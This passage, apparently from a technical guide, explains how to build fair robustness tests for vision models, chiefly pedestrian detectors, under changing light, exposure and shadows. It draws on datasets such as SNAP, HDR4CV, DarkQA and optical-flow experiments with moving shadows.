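Selected test sets are also a poor basis for ranking models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language test sets with each of 18 models. Scores fell for all models, the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did much worse. Filtering also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove examples that test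 skills the task requires, if the selecting model already has those skills. These results come from language tasks, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the input is text or an image.

The two approaches work best in sequence. A tester can collect images the model gets wrong, notice that many contain a second large object, and then build a paired test, with and without such an object, in scenes that nobody selected for difficulty.

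### Checking the labels

A model is marked wrong when it makes a mistake or when the label is wrong, so a filter that keeps failures also collects mislabelled images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have since relabelled. By the new labels, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong on.

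Guo writes the relation as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the images that survive the filter, $\pi$ is their share in the whole collection, $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and $f$ is the share of all images that survive. Here $\pi$ is 11.1%, $f$ is 3.8% and $\theta$ is 61%, so $c$ comes to about 21%. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survive. What a tester hopes to find is a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no model can name, and only 11% of the survivors fit that description.

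ImageNet-A largely avoids this problem. In Guo's sample, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. It covers only 200 classes, chosen to be hard to confuse, and the students who picked the images had memorised those classes. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that another model failed to classify in any of 324 crops, has more label errors. For 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct. Guo recommends that anyone building such a benchmark first run the filter on a relabelled collection and publish the error rate among the images that remain.

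An automatic label check needs to be compared with human judgments. Sivakumar and colleagues showed 699 generated pictures to seven people and compared their answers with the object detector's. The detector had accepted 79 pictures in which the people did not see the labelled object and rejected 99 in which they did. Its reported precision was 84%, so about one in six accepted pictures has a wrong label. The share in the finished set could be higher, because the program then keeps the picture on which the classifier does worst, and the classifier is likely to do badly on a picture labelled "dragonfly" that contains no dragonfly.

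A paired test of shadows or occluders is easier because the tester knows from the original scene where the pedestrian is. The remaining danger is that the shadow or occluder hides the pedestrian completely. A shadow may be too black to see into, or a van may cover a pedestrian whom the scene file still lists.

### Checking for artefacts

Editing alone can make an image harder for a model to recognize, so the natural control is to put images through the same process without the change under test. Sivakumar and colleagues generated plain pictures from captions like "a photo of a dragonfly", and accuracy fell by no more than 1%, so synthetic images were not hard in themselves.

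This control can miss flaws introduced by the generator, which may draw a plain dragonfly well but a worse one when it also has to fit in planets and a teacup. Their comparison of image generators suggests that this matters. After one round of edits, mean accuracy was 77.0% with the generator they chose, 69.3% with a second and 61.3% with a third. Accuracy fell with further edits whichever generator they used, so the edits make the images harder, but the size of the drop depends partly on the generator.

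A tester who edits a shadow onto a pedestrian in a photograph could save two more copies from the same software, one with no shadow and one with the shadow on empty road beside the pedestrian. If the model does worse on the unshaded copy than on the original photograph, that would suggest the software caused the drop.

### Checking that the condition is new to the model

For years, the usual robustness test for image classifiers was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated weather and compression damage to ImageNet pictures. When models were trained on ImageNet, their training data contained few such images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models now train on huge collections of web images, many of them blurred or badly compressed. ImageNet-C may therefore no longer be a distribution shift for these models, and a high score may show only that their training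 data included similar damage.

Their replacement consists of six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Three resemble shadows or occluders: "Stickers" covers parts of the object with pieces of other images, "Geometric Shapes" lays overlapping figures on top of it, and "Luminance Checkerboard" brightens and darkens the picture in alternating squares. Each distortion has five levels, which Li and colleagues chose so that accuracy falls gradually and either people or one model do no better than guessing at the hardest level. Using a model to set the levels conflicts somewhat with the rule about settling them before seeing results, but this matters less here because they evaluated 58 models.

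Very low scores could mean that the distortions had removed the information needed to recognize the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a large model on other images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 88.2% to 97.8% on Luminance Checkerboard, so the distorted images still contained much of that information.

Tree shadows are common in web photographs, so a shaded pedestrian may not be a distribution shift for a model trained on such photographs. Tree shadows still belong in a test of how well the model works on daytime streets, but a good score on them doesn't support a claim about conditions absent from its training data.

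### Checking that people can still answer

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories, giving 11,400 answers in total. The best models matched or beat the best participants on most of the distortions, with the clearest lead on those that cover the object or change its brightness. People still did better in some conditions, such as the strongest level of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines, where they beat every model.

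Human accuracy is therefore no longer an upper limit for models. Testing people on the same images is still useful, because models and people make different mistakes. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. A model with a better average than any person can still fail on images that people find easy, which is good evidence of a fault in the model. When people fail too, as they may when an occluder hides most of the object, the tester has less reason to call the image fair.

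People given enough time recognise nearly everything, so accuracy is a crude measure of difficulty. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) instead measured how long people need to recognise an object. They showed people 4,771 images of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then interrupted further visual processing, and the viewer picked one of 50 categories. Seven people saw each image at each duration, giving 200,382 judgments. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers recognise the object.

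Images that people find easy accounted for slightly under 90% of what the two source collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet, measured. ObjectNet's makers had designed it to be less biased than ImageNet, but its mix of easy and hard images was almost the same. The models of the time did much worse on images that needed longer viewing, while people in the laboratory still got nearly all of them right when given 10 seconds. Mayo and colleagues suspect that the labelling process partly explains the shortage of hard images, since a quick vote among annotators tends to exclude them. A tester who checks labels by deleting every picture on which annotators disagree at first glance will also delete many of the shaded and half-hidden pedestrians that the test is meant to include, so annotators need time to look.

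Viewing time doesn't depend on any model, so it could also help to compare severity levels across factors. If people need about 100 milliseconds to recognize either a half-hidden pedestrian or one in deep shadow, the two levels are about equally hard for human vision, and a model that loses 5 points under occlusion but 20 in shadow has a specific weakness with shadow. Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring a dataset this way costs a few hundred dollars.

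Images that needed longer viewing appeared to have more difficult lighting and more occlusion, but Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing time and existing human annotations of pose, lighting and similar properties. Many home monitors are too slow to show an image for only 17 milliseconds, and accuracy at that duration was half as high in the laboratory as online. Mayo and colleagues also cropped every picture around its object, so viewing time doesn't measure the effort of finding the object in a cluttered scene, which is a large part of a pedestrian detector's job.

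## Building tests with changing light

A tester who wants to know whether the pedestrian detector copes with "changing light" has at least six changes to choose from. Light can vary in its strength, colour and direction, in how unevenly it falls on the scene, in how much glare it causes, and over time. Each of these alters the image differently, and a simple model of a camera helps to separate them:

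$$p = \min\bigl(1,\; k\,(E R + s) + n\bigr)^{1/2.2}$$

$p$ is the stored value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The light arriving from a point in the scene is $ER$, illumination times reflectance. Stray light that scatters inside the lens adds $s$, and $n$ is random noise. The exposure $k$ sets how strongly the camera converts light into signal. The minimum caps the value at the sensor's maximum, and the exponent (gamma encoding) brightens the dark tones before the camera saves the file.

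Dimming all the lamps lowers $E$ by the same factor everywhere, while a coloured lamp changes it by different factors in the red, green and blue channels. Moving a lamp changes $E$ by a different factor on each surface, because a surface gets less light the further it faces away from the lamp. It also moves the highlights and shadows. In a high-contrast scene, $E$ varies so much that no single $k$ suits the whole image. If the camera exposes for a sunlit road, a pedestrian under a bridge comes out nearly black. Glare raises $s$, so it adds to the pixel values instead of multiplying them. For example, adding 20 units of stray light to a coat of brightness 6 and a pavement of brightness 30 gives 26 and 50. The pavement was five times as bright as the coat and is now less than twice as bright.

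Change over time matters most for models that estimate motion. Many methods assume that a moving point keeps its brightness, which Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, a dataset of scale models filmed under artificial night light, write as

$$u\,I_x + v\,I_y + I_t = 0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical movement in pixels per frame, $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the change in brightness from one pixel to the next in those two directions, and $I_t$ is the change from one frame to the next. Take a motionless wall that gets brighter by 2 units per pixel from left to right, and let the lamp fade by 4 units between frames. The equation becomes $2u - 4 = 0$, so the method reports a movement of 2 pixels where nothing moved. A moving shadow can cause the same error in one part of the image.

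### Halving the light and clipping a highlight

Suppose a sensor can record at most 100 units. The table gives its readings for four things in a street, before gamma encoding and without noise:

| | Dark coat | Pavement | White van | Sun reflected in a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light arriving | 6 | 30 | 80 | 160 |
| Recorded | 6 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Recorded at half the light | 3 | 15 | 40 | 80 |
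| Recorded at double the exposure | 12 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Halving the light leaves the pavement five times as bright as the coat. Except for noise and rounding, a program could undo the change by doubling every value. Halving the light also recovers the reflection, which is again twice as bright as the van. A program can't undo clipping, because every value above 100 ends up the same. Doubling the exposure could therefore make a pedestrian in a white coat disappear against the van.

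Gamma encoding makes it easy to darken a photograph too much when editing it. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, halving the light lowers a stored value of 200 to about 146. Halving the stored value instead, to 100, is equivalent to making the light about 4.6 times weaker.

### Photographing one scene under several lamps

With controlled lamps, a tester can photograph the same scene under different lighting and keep a real camera's noise and glare. In *HDR4CV*, Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021) built a tunnel, a street and a group of faces from cardboard cutouts and scale models. They lit each scene in four ways: evenly, dimly as at night, with strong contrast, and with a bright lamp shining towards the camera. A camera on a motorised rail stopped at 100 positions about 8 mm apart and photographed the scene under every lighting at each stop, so the frames match across lightings. The exception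 is the glare images of the face scene, which needed a different lens and their own evenly lit reference. Hanji and colleagues also checked the lamps for flicker, which would have added an unplanned change over time.

Each model's output under even light served as the correct answer for its output under the other lamps, so nobody had to label the images by hand. This saves a lot of work (labelling one large vehicle dataset took 11 person-months), but it measures only change, so missing the same person under every lamp doesn't lower a detector's score. Hanji and colleagues looked through the outputs under even light and found that the models had detected almost every object, which limits the problem here.

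These are the scores of three face detectors of the time, where 1 means that the boxes cover exactly the same area as under even light:

| Face detector | Night | High contrast | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| MMOD | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| SSD | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Dimming the lamps barely affected MMOD. High contrast was much harder for it because a spotlight on one face left five of the six faces underexposed, and a test that only dimmed the lamps would have missed this. The object detector YOLOv3 had its lowest score (0.52) in the tunnel at night, so the hardest lighting depends on the scene as well as the model.

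The motion estimator RAFT had an average error of 54.7 pixels on the faces at night, against 0.13 for an older method. RAFT's average was so high mainly because it estimated very fast movement in a dark part of the laboratory beyond the lit scene. Results also changed when Hanji and colleagues replaced gamma encoding with a logarithmic curve, which keeps more contrast in dark areas. This change improved detection under high contrast but worsened it at night and under glare, so a tester needs to report how the camera encoded the images.

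The usual flaw of this method is that its scenes are artificial. Cardboard doesn't reflect light the way skin, cloth and car paint do, and few laboratories can relight a full-sized street.

### When the camera cancels the change

In the formula, $k$ multiplies $E$. A camera that doubles its exposure when the light halves therefore stores almost the same picture, and one that halves its exposure under constant light produces a picture that looks like dusk. Three settings determine $k$: exposure time, the size of the lens opening (aperture) and the sensor's gain, which cameras list as ISO. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, combine them into an exposure value,

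$$EV = \log_2\frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2\frac{ISO}{100},$$

where $t$ is the exposure time in seconds and $N$ is the F-number, which is larger for a smaller opening. Raising EV by one, which photographers call a stop, halves the exposure. At F-number 8, an exposure of 1/125 of a second at ISO 100 and one of 1/1000 at ISO 800 both give an EV of about 13, so the two pictures are equally bright.

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 tabletop scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or keyboards, on grey cloth in a blacked-out room. They used two light levels, 1,000 lux (an overcast day) and 10 lux (twilight), and changed the camera's settings one stop at a time. They report over 700 combinations of settings, but the values they list give 18 × 7 × 5 = 630 per light level. After they discarded pictures that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained. One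 pass through the settings took 40 to 60 minutes, so photographing all the scenes at both light levels took at least 130 hours.

The brighter light level was 100 times the dimmer one, a difference of 6.6 stops. The camera's automatic setting was close to EV 11 at the higher level and EV 5 at the lower one, so automatic exposure cancelled about six of those stops. A tester who dimmed the lamps but left the camera on automatic would have shown the models two sets of almost equally bright pictures, and might have concluded that the models were robust to darkness.

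A camera that compensates for dimmer light can change the image in other ways. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves, a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and higher gain amplifies noise along with the signal. If a street camera compensated for a six-stop drop in light with exposure time alone, the exposure would lengthen from 1/125 of a second to about half a second, during which a pedestrian walks some 70 centimetres. The detector might then fail because of the blur, and the tester would wrongly attribute the failure to low light.

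A test has to either fix the exposure or record it. Fixing it isolates the effect of less light reaching the sensor. Leaving it on automatic and recording the settings for every frame measures how the camera and model perform together, which is closer to real use. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) does both in its ImageNet-ES dataset, with five automatic shots and 27 manual settings for each test picture and light condition. Several fixed settings are better than one because, as *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) argues, no single setting is best for every scene.

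ImageNet-ES has a different weakness because its images are photographs of pictures on a monitor. The monitor emits its own light, so switching off the room lamp barely dims the pictured object. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a successor called ImageNet-ES-Diverse uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting instead.

### What SNAP found

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models (VLMs). Only two classifiers matched their ImageNet accuracy when averaged over all exposures, and the others lost between 10% and 50%. On pictures within two stops of the automatic exposure setting, eight of the ten best classifiers did at least as well as on ImageNet, so for them most of the loss came from badly exposed pictures. Classifiers did worse on pictures that were too dark than on ones that were too bright, while detectors did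 worse on the bright ones. One very large classifier still got over 70% right on pictures that look almost completely black or white.

The researchers also showed 8,600 of the pictures to 43 people, each for a fifth of a second. Averaged over all exposures, people answered 66% of the questions correctly and the best VLM answered 77%. On well-exposed pictures, people reached 89% and the three best VLMs 77% to 80%. People's overall average was lower than the best VLM's because they could only guess on very dark pictures.

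The models also gave different answers to pictures of one scene taken with different camera settings but the same overall exposure. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these groups of pictures. That figure is probably too low, because a group counts as inconsistent only if the standard deviation of its scores is larger than their mean. If each picture scores 0 or 1 and the model is right on a share $q$ of them, the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which exceeds 1 only when $q$ is below one half. A classifier that is right on 60% of the nearly identical pictures in a group therefore counts as consistent.

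Training data may explain part of this. In 13 common image collections, 72% of the photographs with exposure information were taken in automatic modes, so models train on few badly exposed pictures. However, most of the images have no exposure information.

### Recording real days and nights

Real recordings contain the light that the detector will encounter in use, but the tester can't control that light, and the scene changes along with it. After dark, the same street has fewer people, the shop windows are lit and cars have their headlights on. A drop in accuracy then reflects all of these changes, as well as the loss of daylight.

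*EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by pairing day and night videos from a walker's viewpoint, matched in place and action. Some are real recordings and others are rendered, which makes them easier to match. The daytime video also helps with labelling, because an annotator can check it to see what the dark one contains. *EgoNight* has 3,658 questions with answers, and leading models did worse at night. *Seeing in the Dark* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) uses day and night video recorded with smart glasses. It also reconstructs the camera's position and the 3D shape of the surroundings, which would let a tester find frames of the same place. This approach requires filming everything twice and labelling images in which the annotators may see very little.

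### Rendering the light

A renderer gives complete control. The tester can move the sun and leave every other object alone, and the software knows where the pedestrian is. Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, placed one person in a desert, a field or a wharf, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera, in morning, noon, evening or midnight light. Rendering took about 536 hours of graphics-processor time. They then asked models whether a person was visible. These are four of the 18 results, averaged over the distances:

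| Model | Day, accuracy | Night, accuracy | Night, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x (detector) | 78.0% | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0% | 86.3% | 52.4% |

Gemma 3 4B has the highest accuracy by day and by night, but it has a low macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases. That pattern fits a model that answers "yes" to almost everything. Because every scene contains one person, such a model would score about 100% by day whatever the image showed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the better choice on this evidence.

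The person's location doesn't determine whether anyone could see them at midnight, so Yee and colleagues collected 2,000 human judgments of visibility and trained a program on them to label the rest. The program agreed with people about 90% of the time, so roughly one night label in ten may be wrong.

Full control also lets a tester search for lighting that causes mistakes. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on half a million rendered images with randomly placed lamps and cameras. Starting from images that a classifier got right, a search program adjusted the lamps' position, size and colour. In 42% of cases it found a mistake after changing the lighting settings by 6.5% on average, while staying within the range used in training. Since the program searched for mistakes, 42% is not a failure rate for ordinary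 lighting.

Rendered images are usually too clean. Hanji and colleagues point out that they may lack the noise, rounding and glare that a real camera adds, and that a realistic scene takes skilled people a lot of work to build.

### Editing existing photographs

Editing a photograph takes little effort, and the original labels usually still apply. Scaling the brightness needs only arithmetic. Changing the light's direction is much harder, because a program has to infer the shapes in the scene and generate new shadows. *UniLumos* (2025) presents such a relighting program for images and video, and tests whether the requested kind of light appears in the result. General video generators often did better at this than specialised relighting programs. A VLM judged the results, which would be a poor check for a test of VLMs, since the judge and the tested model may misread light in the same way.

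Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, first released as DarkEQA, use brightness edits to test VLMs meant for household robots. They took 3,911 views of scanned homes and wrote rules that generate about 9,400 questions, such as which object is closest or what colour something is. Each view has five severity levels, which reduce the light by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. To do this correctly, they undo the gamma encoding, scale the values and encode them again:

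$$x' = \left(2^{-\Delta EV}\, x^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2}.$$

At 9 stops, the light is 512 times weaker, and a white pixel falls from 255 to 15. An ordinary 8-bit file then has only 16 levels per colour for the whole picture, so even this edit loses detail.

Every model got worse as the images got darker. At the two hardest levels, accuracies of 30% to 35% were no better than random guessing (33%). At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the question text. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B mostly erred by missing objects. At the darkest level, it missed 89% of the objects that were present and wrongly reported only 5% of those that were absent. It also answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, though black was right for 15%.

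In a second experiment with open-ended questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 75.0% on the original pictures to 66.8% at the fourth level, while people fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. This complicates the rule that a test is fair only if people can still answer. A picture that looks black to a person can still give a program small but distinct pixel values, so a fairer check would let people brighten the picture. Some of GPT-4o's lead at the fourth level may also come from guessing what homes usually contain.

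### Whether an edit can stand in for darkness

Rueff and colleagues argue that a darkened daytime photograph differs from a real night photograph. Daylight images lack the near-infrared light that dominates natural nights, and changing the exposure time or gain produces noise that doesn't match the amount of light. The missing infrared matters mainly for night-vision cameras, because ordinary colour cameras usually block it, but the mismatched noise affects both kinds of camera.

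They measured the loss on scale models under lamps calibrated to five night levels, from a full moon (up to 1 lux) to an overcast, moonless night (down to 0.0001 lux). *SNAP*'s lower light level is ten times brighter than the brightest of these. The correlation between each frame and an aligned, well-lit version was 0.99 at the first level, 0.88 at the third, 0.51 at the fourth and 0.23 at the fifth. At the fourth and fifth levels, the noise was stronger than the picture. Darkening an image by multiplying every pixel by the same fraction removes far less information than a dark night does, because the correlation stays at exactly 1 until pixel values have to be rounded.

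Editing an image can isolate one cause of a model's errors. Park and colleagues made two versions of every dark image, one with only the brightness lowered and one with simulated sensor noise as well. Accuracy fell in both versions, and fell further with noise. Photographs taken on a real night don't allow this comparison. They also compared their edits with real dark photographs from an indoor camera, measuring how far the noise in each edit differed from real noise. The brightness-only edit scored 14.8 and the version with noise scored 3.3, where 0 is a perfect match.

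That supports the noisy version, but only for one camera, and it compares images instead of model accuracy. The noise may also not change realistically with the light level. Park and colleagues call it level-dependent, but the procedure they describe draws the noise strength from the same range each time and then dims the noise and picture together. In a real camera, the noise grows relative to the picture as the light fades.

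A model that does well on artificially darkened photographs may still fail at night, when noise can hide a pedestrian. A model that does badly on them may do better at night than the result suggests, because the camera's automatic exposure would brighten the real picture. Darkening a photograph can therefore show that low pixel values alone are enough to cause an error, but claims about performance at night require tests on photographs taken in the dark.

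### Judging colour and material under different lights

Perceptual constancy is the ability to judge a property, such as colour, correctly when the light changes. Some tasks require it, but a detector can find a pedestrian under an orange street lamp without working out the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Suppose a lamp gives 100 units of red light, 60 of green and 30 of blue. A white coat that reflects 90% of each sends 90, 54 and 27 units to the camera. An orange coat that reflects 90% of red, 54% of green and 27% of blue sends the same amounts under white light of 100 units per colour, so the model has to use the rest of the scene to tell the two coats apart.

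Cameras can also cancel this change through white balance, which rescales red, green and blue until white things look white. *HDR4CV* and *SNAP* both set the white balance separately for each lighting condition, so neither tests the effect of coloured light well.

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 33 VLMs on 253 tasks about colour, size and shape. The models did worst on colour, where most scored either 40% to 50% or 70% to 80%. Larger models tended to do better, but model size explained only 16% of the variation in colour scores. People did better than the models throughout, partly because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of their seven participants answered correctly.

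Newer models have caught up with people on at least one such task. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) uses rendered images of single objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of light. In the simplest task, a person or model sees a reference object and picks which of two others has the same material. When only the light changed, the best of 12 VLMs, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When only the shape changed, people did better, with 83.1% against 74.1%. The weakest models scored 50%, the same as guessing. People took part online, on their own screens, so a lead of under three points is weak evidence that the model is better than people at discounting the light.

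## Building tests with strong and moving shadows

A cast shadow is a dark region on a surface where another object blocks the light. It darkens only part of a scene, whereas dimming a lamp darkens all of it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Shadow Detection*, distinguish cast shadows from self shadows, which are the parts of an object that get no direct light because the object itself blocks it. A pedestrian in low sun has a self shadow on one side of the coat and a long cast shadow on the road. To add tree shadows to this scene without changing anything else, a tester has to block some of the sunlight, because moving the sun would also change the self shadow on the coat.

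### Five properties of a shadow

A shadow's darkness is easiest to compare across scenes as the ratio of the light reaching the surface inside the shadow to the light reaching it outside. For the tree shadow on grey pavement, with 20 units of light inside and 100 outside, the ratio is 0.2. In *Shadow Detection*, a survey of methods for finding shadows in video, Sanin, Sanderson and Lovell (2012) point out that the skylight left in an outdoor shadow is bluer than sunlight. An editing program that multiplies red, green and blue all by 0.2 therefore gives the shadow the wrong colour.

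A shadow's edge gets blurrier as the object gets farther from the surface it shades. The sun is a disc about half a degree across, so the edge fades over a strip about 1% as wide as that distance. A hat brim 10 centimetres from a face gives an edge about a millimetre wide, and a branch 10 metres from the road gives one about 9 centimetres wide, or more if the sunlight arrives at a slant. A cable 2 centimetres thick and 8 metres above the road is so thin that it covers at most a third of the sun's disc, so its shadow is a faint band. A renderer that treats the sun as a single point would draw a crisp dark line there, which is a very different test for a program that looks for lines on the road.

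Shape includes the size and number of the shadows as well as their outline. Hu and colleagues compared three collections of shadow photographs on these and other properties. Two older collections, ISTD and SBU, average 1.5 and 3.4 separate shadows per image. Their own, CUHK-Shadow, averages 7.5, with generally lower contrast and a wider range of sizes and positions. They then measured the balanced error rate of DSDNet, a leading shadow detector at the time, on each collection. This rate is the average of two shares: the shadow pixels the detector missed and the other pixels it wrongly marked as shadow. It was 2.2% on ISTD, 3.5% on SBU and 8.1% on CUHK-Shadow. The collections differ in too many ways to say which property caused the increase, but a test with one shadow near the middle of each picture would not have revealed it.

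The same shadow can cause different errors depending on where it falls. A shadow across a pedestrian's chest cuts the outline in two. A shadow at the feet joins the body and makes the shape longer, and one on empty road may itself look like a person.

The best unit for a shadow's speed is pixels per frame, recorded along with the frame rate. When the sun is halfway up the sky, its movement shifts the tip of a five-metre tree's shadow by less than a millimetre per second, so in a short clip only wind, a passing object or a moving camera makes a shadow move visibly.

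### What a moving shadow adds

If nothing in the scene moves, a still shadow looks the same in every frame. It can even help a motion estimator by adding an edge to plain pavement. A moving shadow changes the brightness of surfaces that stay still, which breaks the constant-brightness assumption behind many motion estimators.

Suppose the pavement has brightness 30 in the sun and 6 in the shadow, and the shadow's edge moves 5 pixels to the right between two frames. A strip 5 pixels wide drops from 30 to 6. A program that matches each small patch to the most similar patch in the next frame finds the edge 5 pixels to the right and reports that the pavement moved. Cracks and stains in the pavement are evidence that it didn't, but on a plain surface the shadow's edge is the only thing to match.

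A shadow counts as moving if it moves relative to the surface it falls on. When a pedestrian walks through the still shadow of a tree, for example, the shadow's edge slides across the pedestrian's coat. To measure the effect of movement separately from that of darkness, a tester can render the same walk with no shadow, with a shadow fixed to the coat, and with a shadow that slides across it.

Moving shadows were a known problem in computer vision long before neural networks. Early surveillance programs used background subtraction, which builds a picture of the empty scene and marks every pixel that differs from it as foreground. A stationary shadow can become part of this picture, but a walker's shadow moves with the walker and changes the brightness by a similar amount, so the program marks both as foreground. According to Sanin and colleagues, shadows can then join several people into one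 region. A tracking program may also lose someone because its record of their appearance includes pieces of shaded floor.

Sanin and colleagues compared five ways of removing these shadows. They described their test videos by the size, strength and direction of the shadows and by the speed of the objects, which ranged from 1 to 35 pixels per frame. They scored each method with two rates,

$$\eta = \frac{TP_S}{TP_S + FN_S}, \qquad \xi = \frac{TP_F}{TP_F + FN_F}.$$

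Here $\eta$ is the share of shadow pixels that the method labels as shadow, and $\xi$ is the share of object pixels that it keeps as object. A tester needs both, because a method that labels everything as shadow gets 100% on $\eta$ and 0% on $\xi$. The method that compared the texture of large regions with that of the empty scene did best on every video. The simplest method, which assumed that shaded grass is darker but the same green, was sensitive to noise.

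Labelling was also difficult, because people find it hard to say exactly where a cast shadow ends. Sanin and colleagues had a program mark the foreground, then sorted the marked pixels into object and shadow by hand, so their test leaves out any faint shadow the program missed. The Change Detection 2014 benchmark later included a separate set of shadow videos. *Cast and Self Shadow Segmentation in Video Sequences* (2016) used this benchmark to test another method of separating objects from their shadows.

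Neural networks later replaced earlier methods of finding shadows in video, but their outputs flickered. In *Learning Shadow Correspondence for Video Shadow Detection*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that when the light changed, a network's internal description of a shadow could resemble that of a dark, unshaded area a few frames later more than that of the same shadow. Scores computed frame by frame don't reveal flicker, because a program that finds the left half of a shadow in odd frames and the right half in even frames can score the same as one that finds the left half every time. Ding and colleagues therefore added a measure of temporal stability, the overlap between the outputs for neighbouring frames after correcting for movement.

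### Filming a scene in which only the light moves

Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction the image has moved at each pixel since the previous frame. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that people labelling real video for optical flow need several hours to track a few dozen points through a few seconds of footage. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Real-World Evaluation of Optical Flow with Varying Lighting Conditions*, Ge (2025) avoided this work by filming scenes in which only the light moved. The correct motion is zero at every pixel, so any motion in a model's output is a false alarm.

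The correct optical flow for a shadow moving across a still surface depends on what the model is for. Ge defines optical flow as the apparent motion of brightness patterns, and by that definition the shadow's edge moves. Zero flow is correct only if the model is supposed to follow surfaces and objects, as it is in a car or a robot. Anyone who builds such a test should first state what the model is for.

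Ge put a phone on a tripod in the corner of a living room at night, facing some bookshelves and lamps, and used a second phone's flashlight to cast shadows. Ge moved some shadows by passing an object in front of the flashlight and others by changing the flashlight's angle. A passing object changes the light only where its shadow falls, but turning the flashlight also changes the shading on the other surfaces it lights. Two more indoor conditions were glare, with the flashlight just outside the picture, and changing intensity, which Ge produced by switching lamps on and off or turning a dimmer. For each condition, Ge hand-picked 20 pairs of frames that showed the effect clearly.

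Ge filmed sunny outdoor scenes at ten places, including the shadows of leaves on grass and pavement. A program took the first 20 pairs of images from each place, with the two images in each pair ten frames (a third of a second) apart.

The thesis compares four models. RAFT starts with a rough estimate and refines it repeatedly. SEA-RAFT is a later model based on RAFT. GMFlow compares each point in one frame with every point in the other. FlowDiffuser produces its estimate with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators.

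### End-point error and the share of bad pixels

The end-point error (EPE) is the average distance between the estimated and the true motion. For $N$ pixels with estimated motion $(u_i, v_i)$ and true motion $(u_i^*, v_i^*)$,

$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(u_i-u_i^*)^2 + (v_i-v_i^*)^2}.$$

In a scene without motion, this is the average length of the motion that the model wrongly predicts. The other measure is the share of bad pixels, which are those whose error exceeds 3 pixels or 5% of the true motion, whichever is larger. When the true motion is zero, the limit is 3 pixels. Ge calls this measure "F1-all", but it is unrelated to the F1 score for detectors.

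These are the results, with the EPE in pixels followed by the share of bad pixels:

| Condition | RAFT | GMFlow | SEA-RAFT | FlowDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shadows | 13.35; 14.43% | 7.15; 34.90% | 4.09; 14.94% | 28.56; 42.77% |
| Changing intensity | 12.24; 16.35% | 4.35; 28.67% | 6.84; 13.16% | 22.89; 30.92% |
| Glare | 0.31; 0.13% | 3.03; 5.36% | 0.26; 0.58% | 0.37; 0.39% |
| Outdoor shadows | 1.94; 3.01% | 2.57; 7.21% | 1.53; 3.34% | 3.92; 6.16% |

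FlowDiffuser handled glare about as well as RAFT but did worst under moving shadows on both measures. It estimated an average movement of almost 29 pixels in images 1,242 pixels wide. A test of difficult light that included only glare would have missed this weakness.

Under moving shadows, GMFlow's average error (EPE) was about half of RAFT's, but GMFlow had more than twice as many bad pixels. RAFT's average was higher because its bad pixels had much larger errors. Pixels that aren't bad have errors between 0 and 3 pixels, so RAFT's bad pixels must have been off by about 75 to 93 pixels on average to produce its EPE of 13.35. GMFlow's were off by only about 15 to 20 pixels on average.

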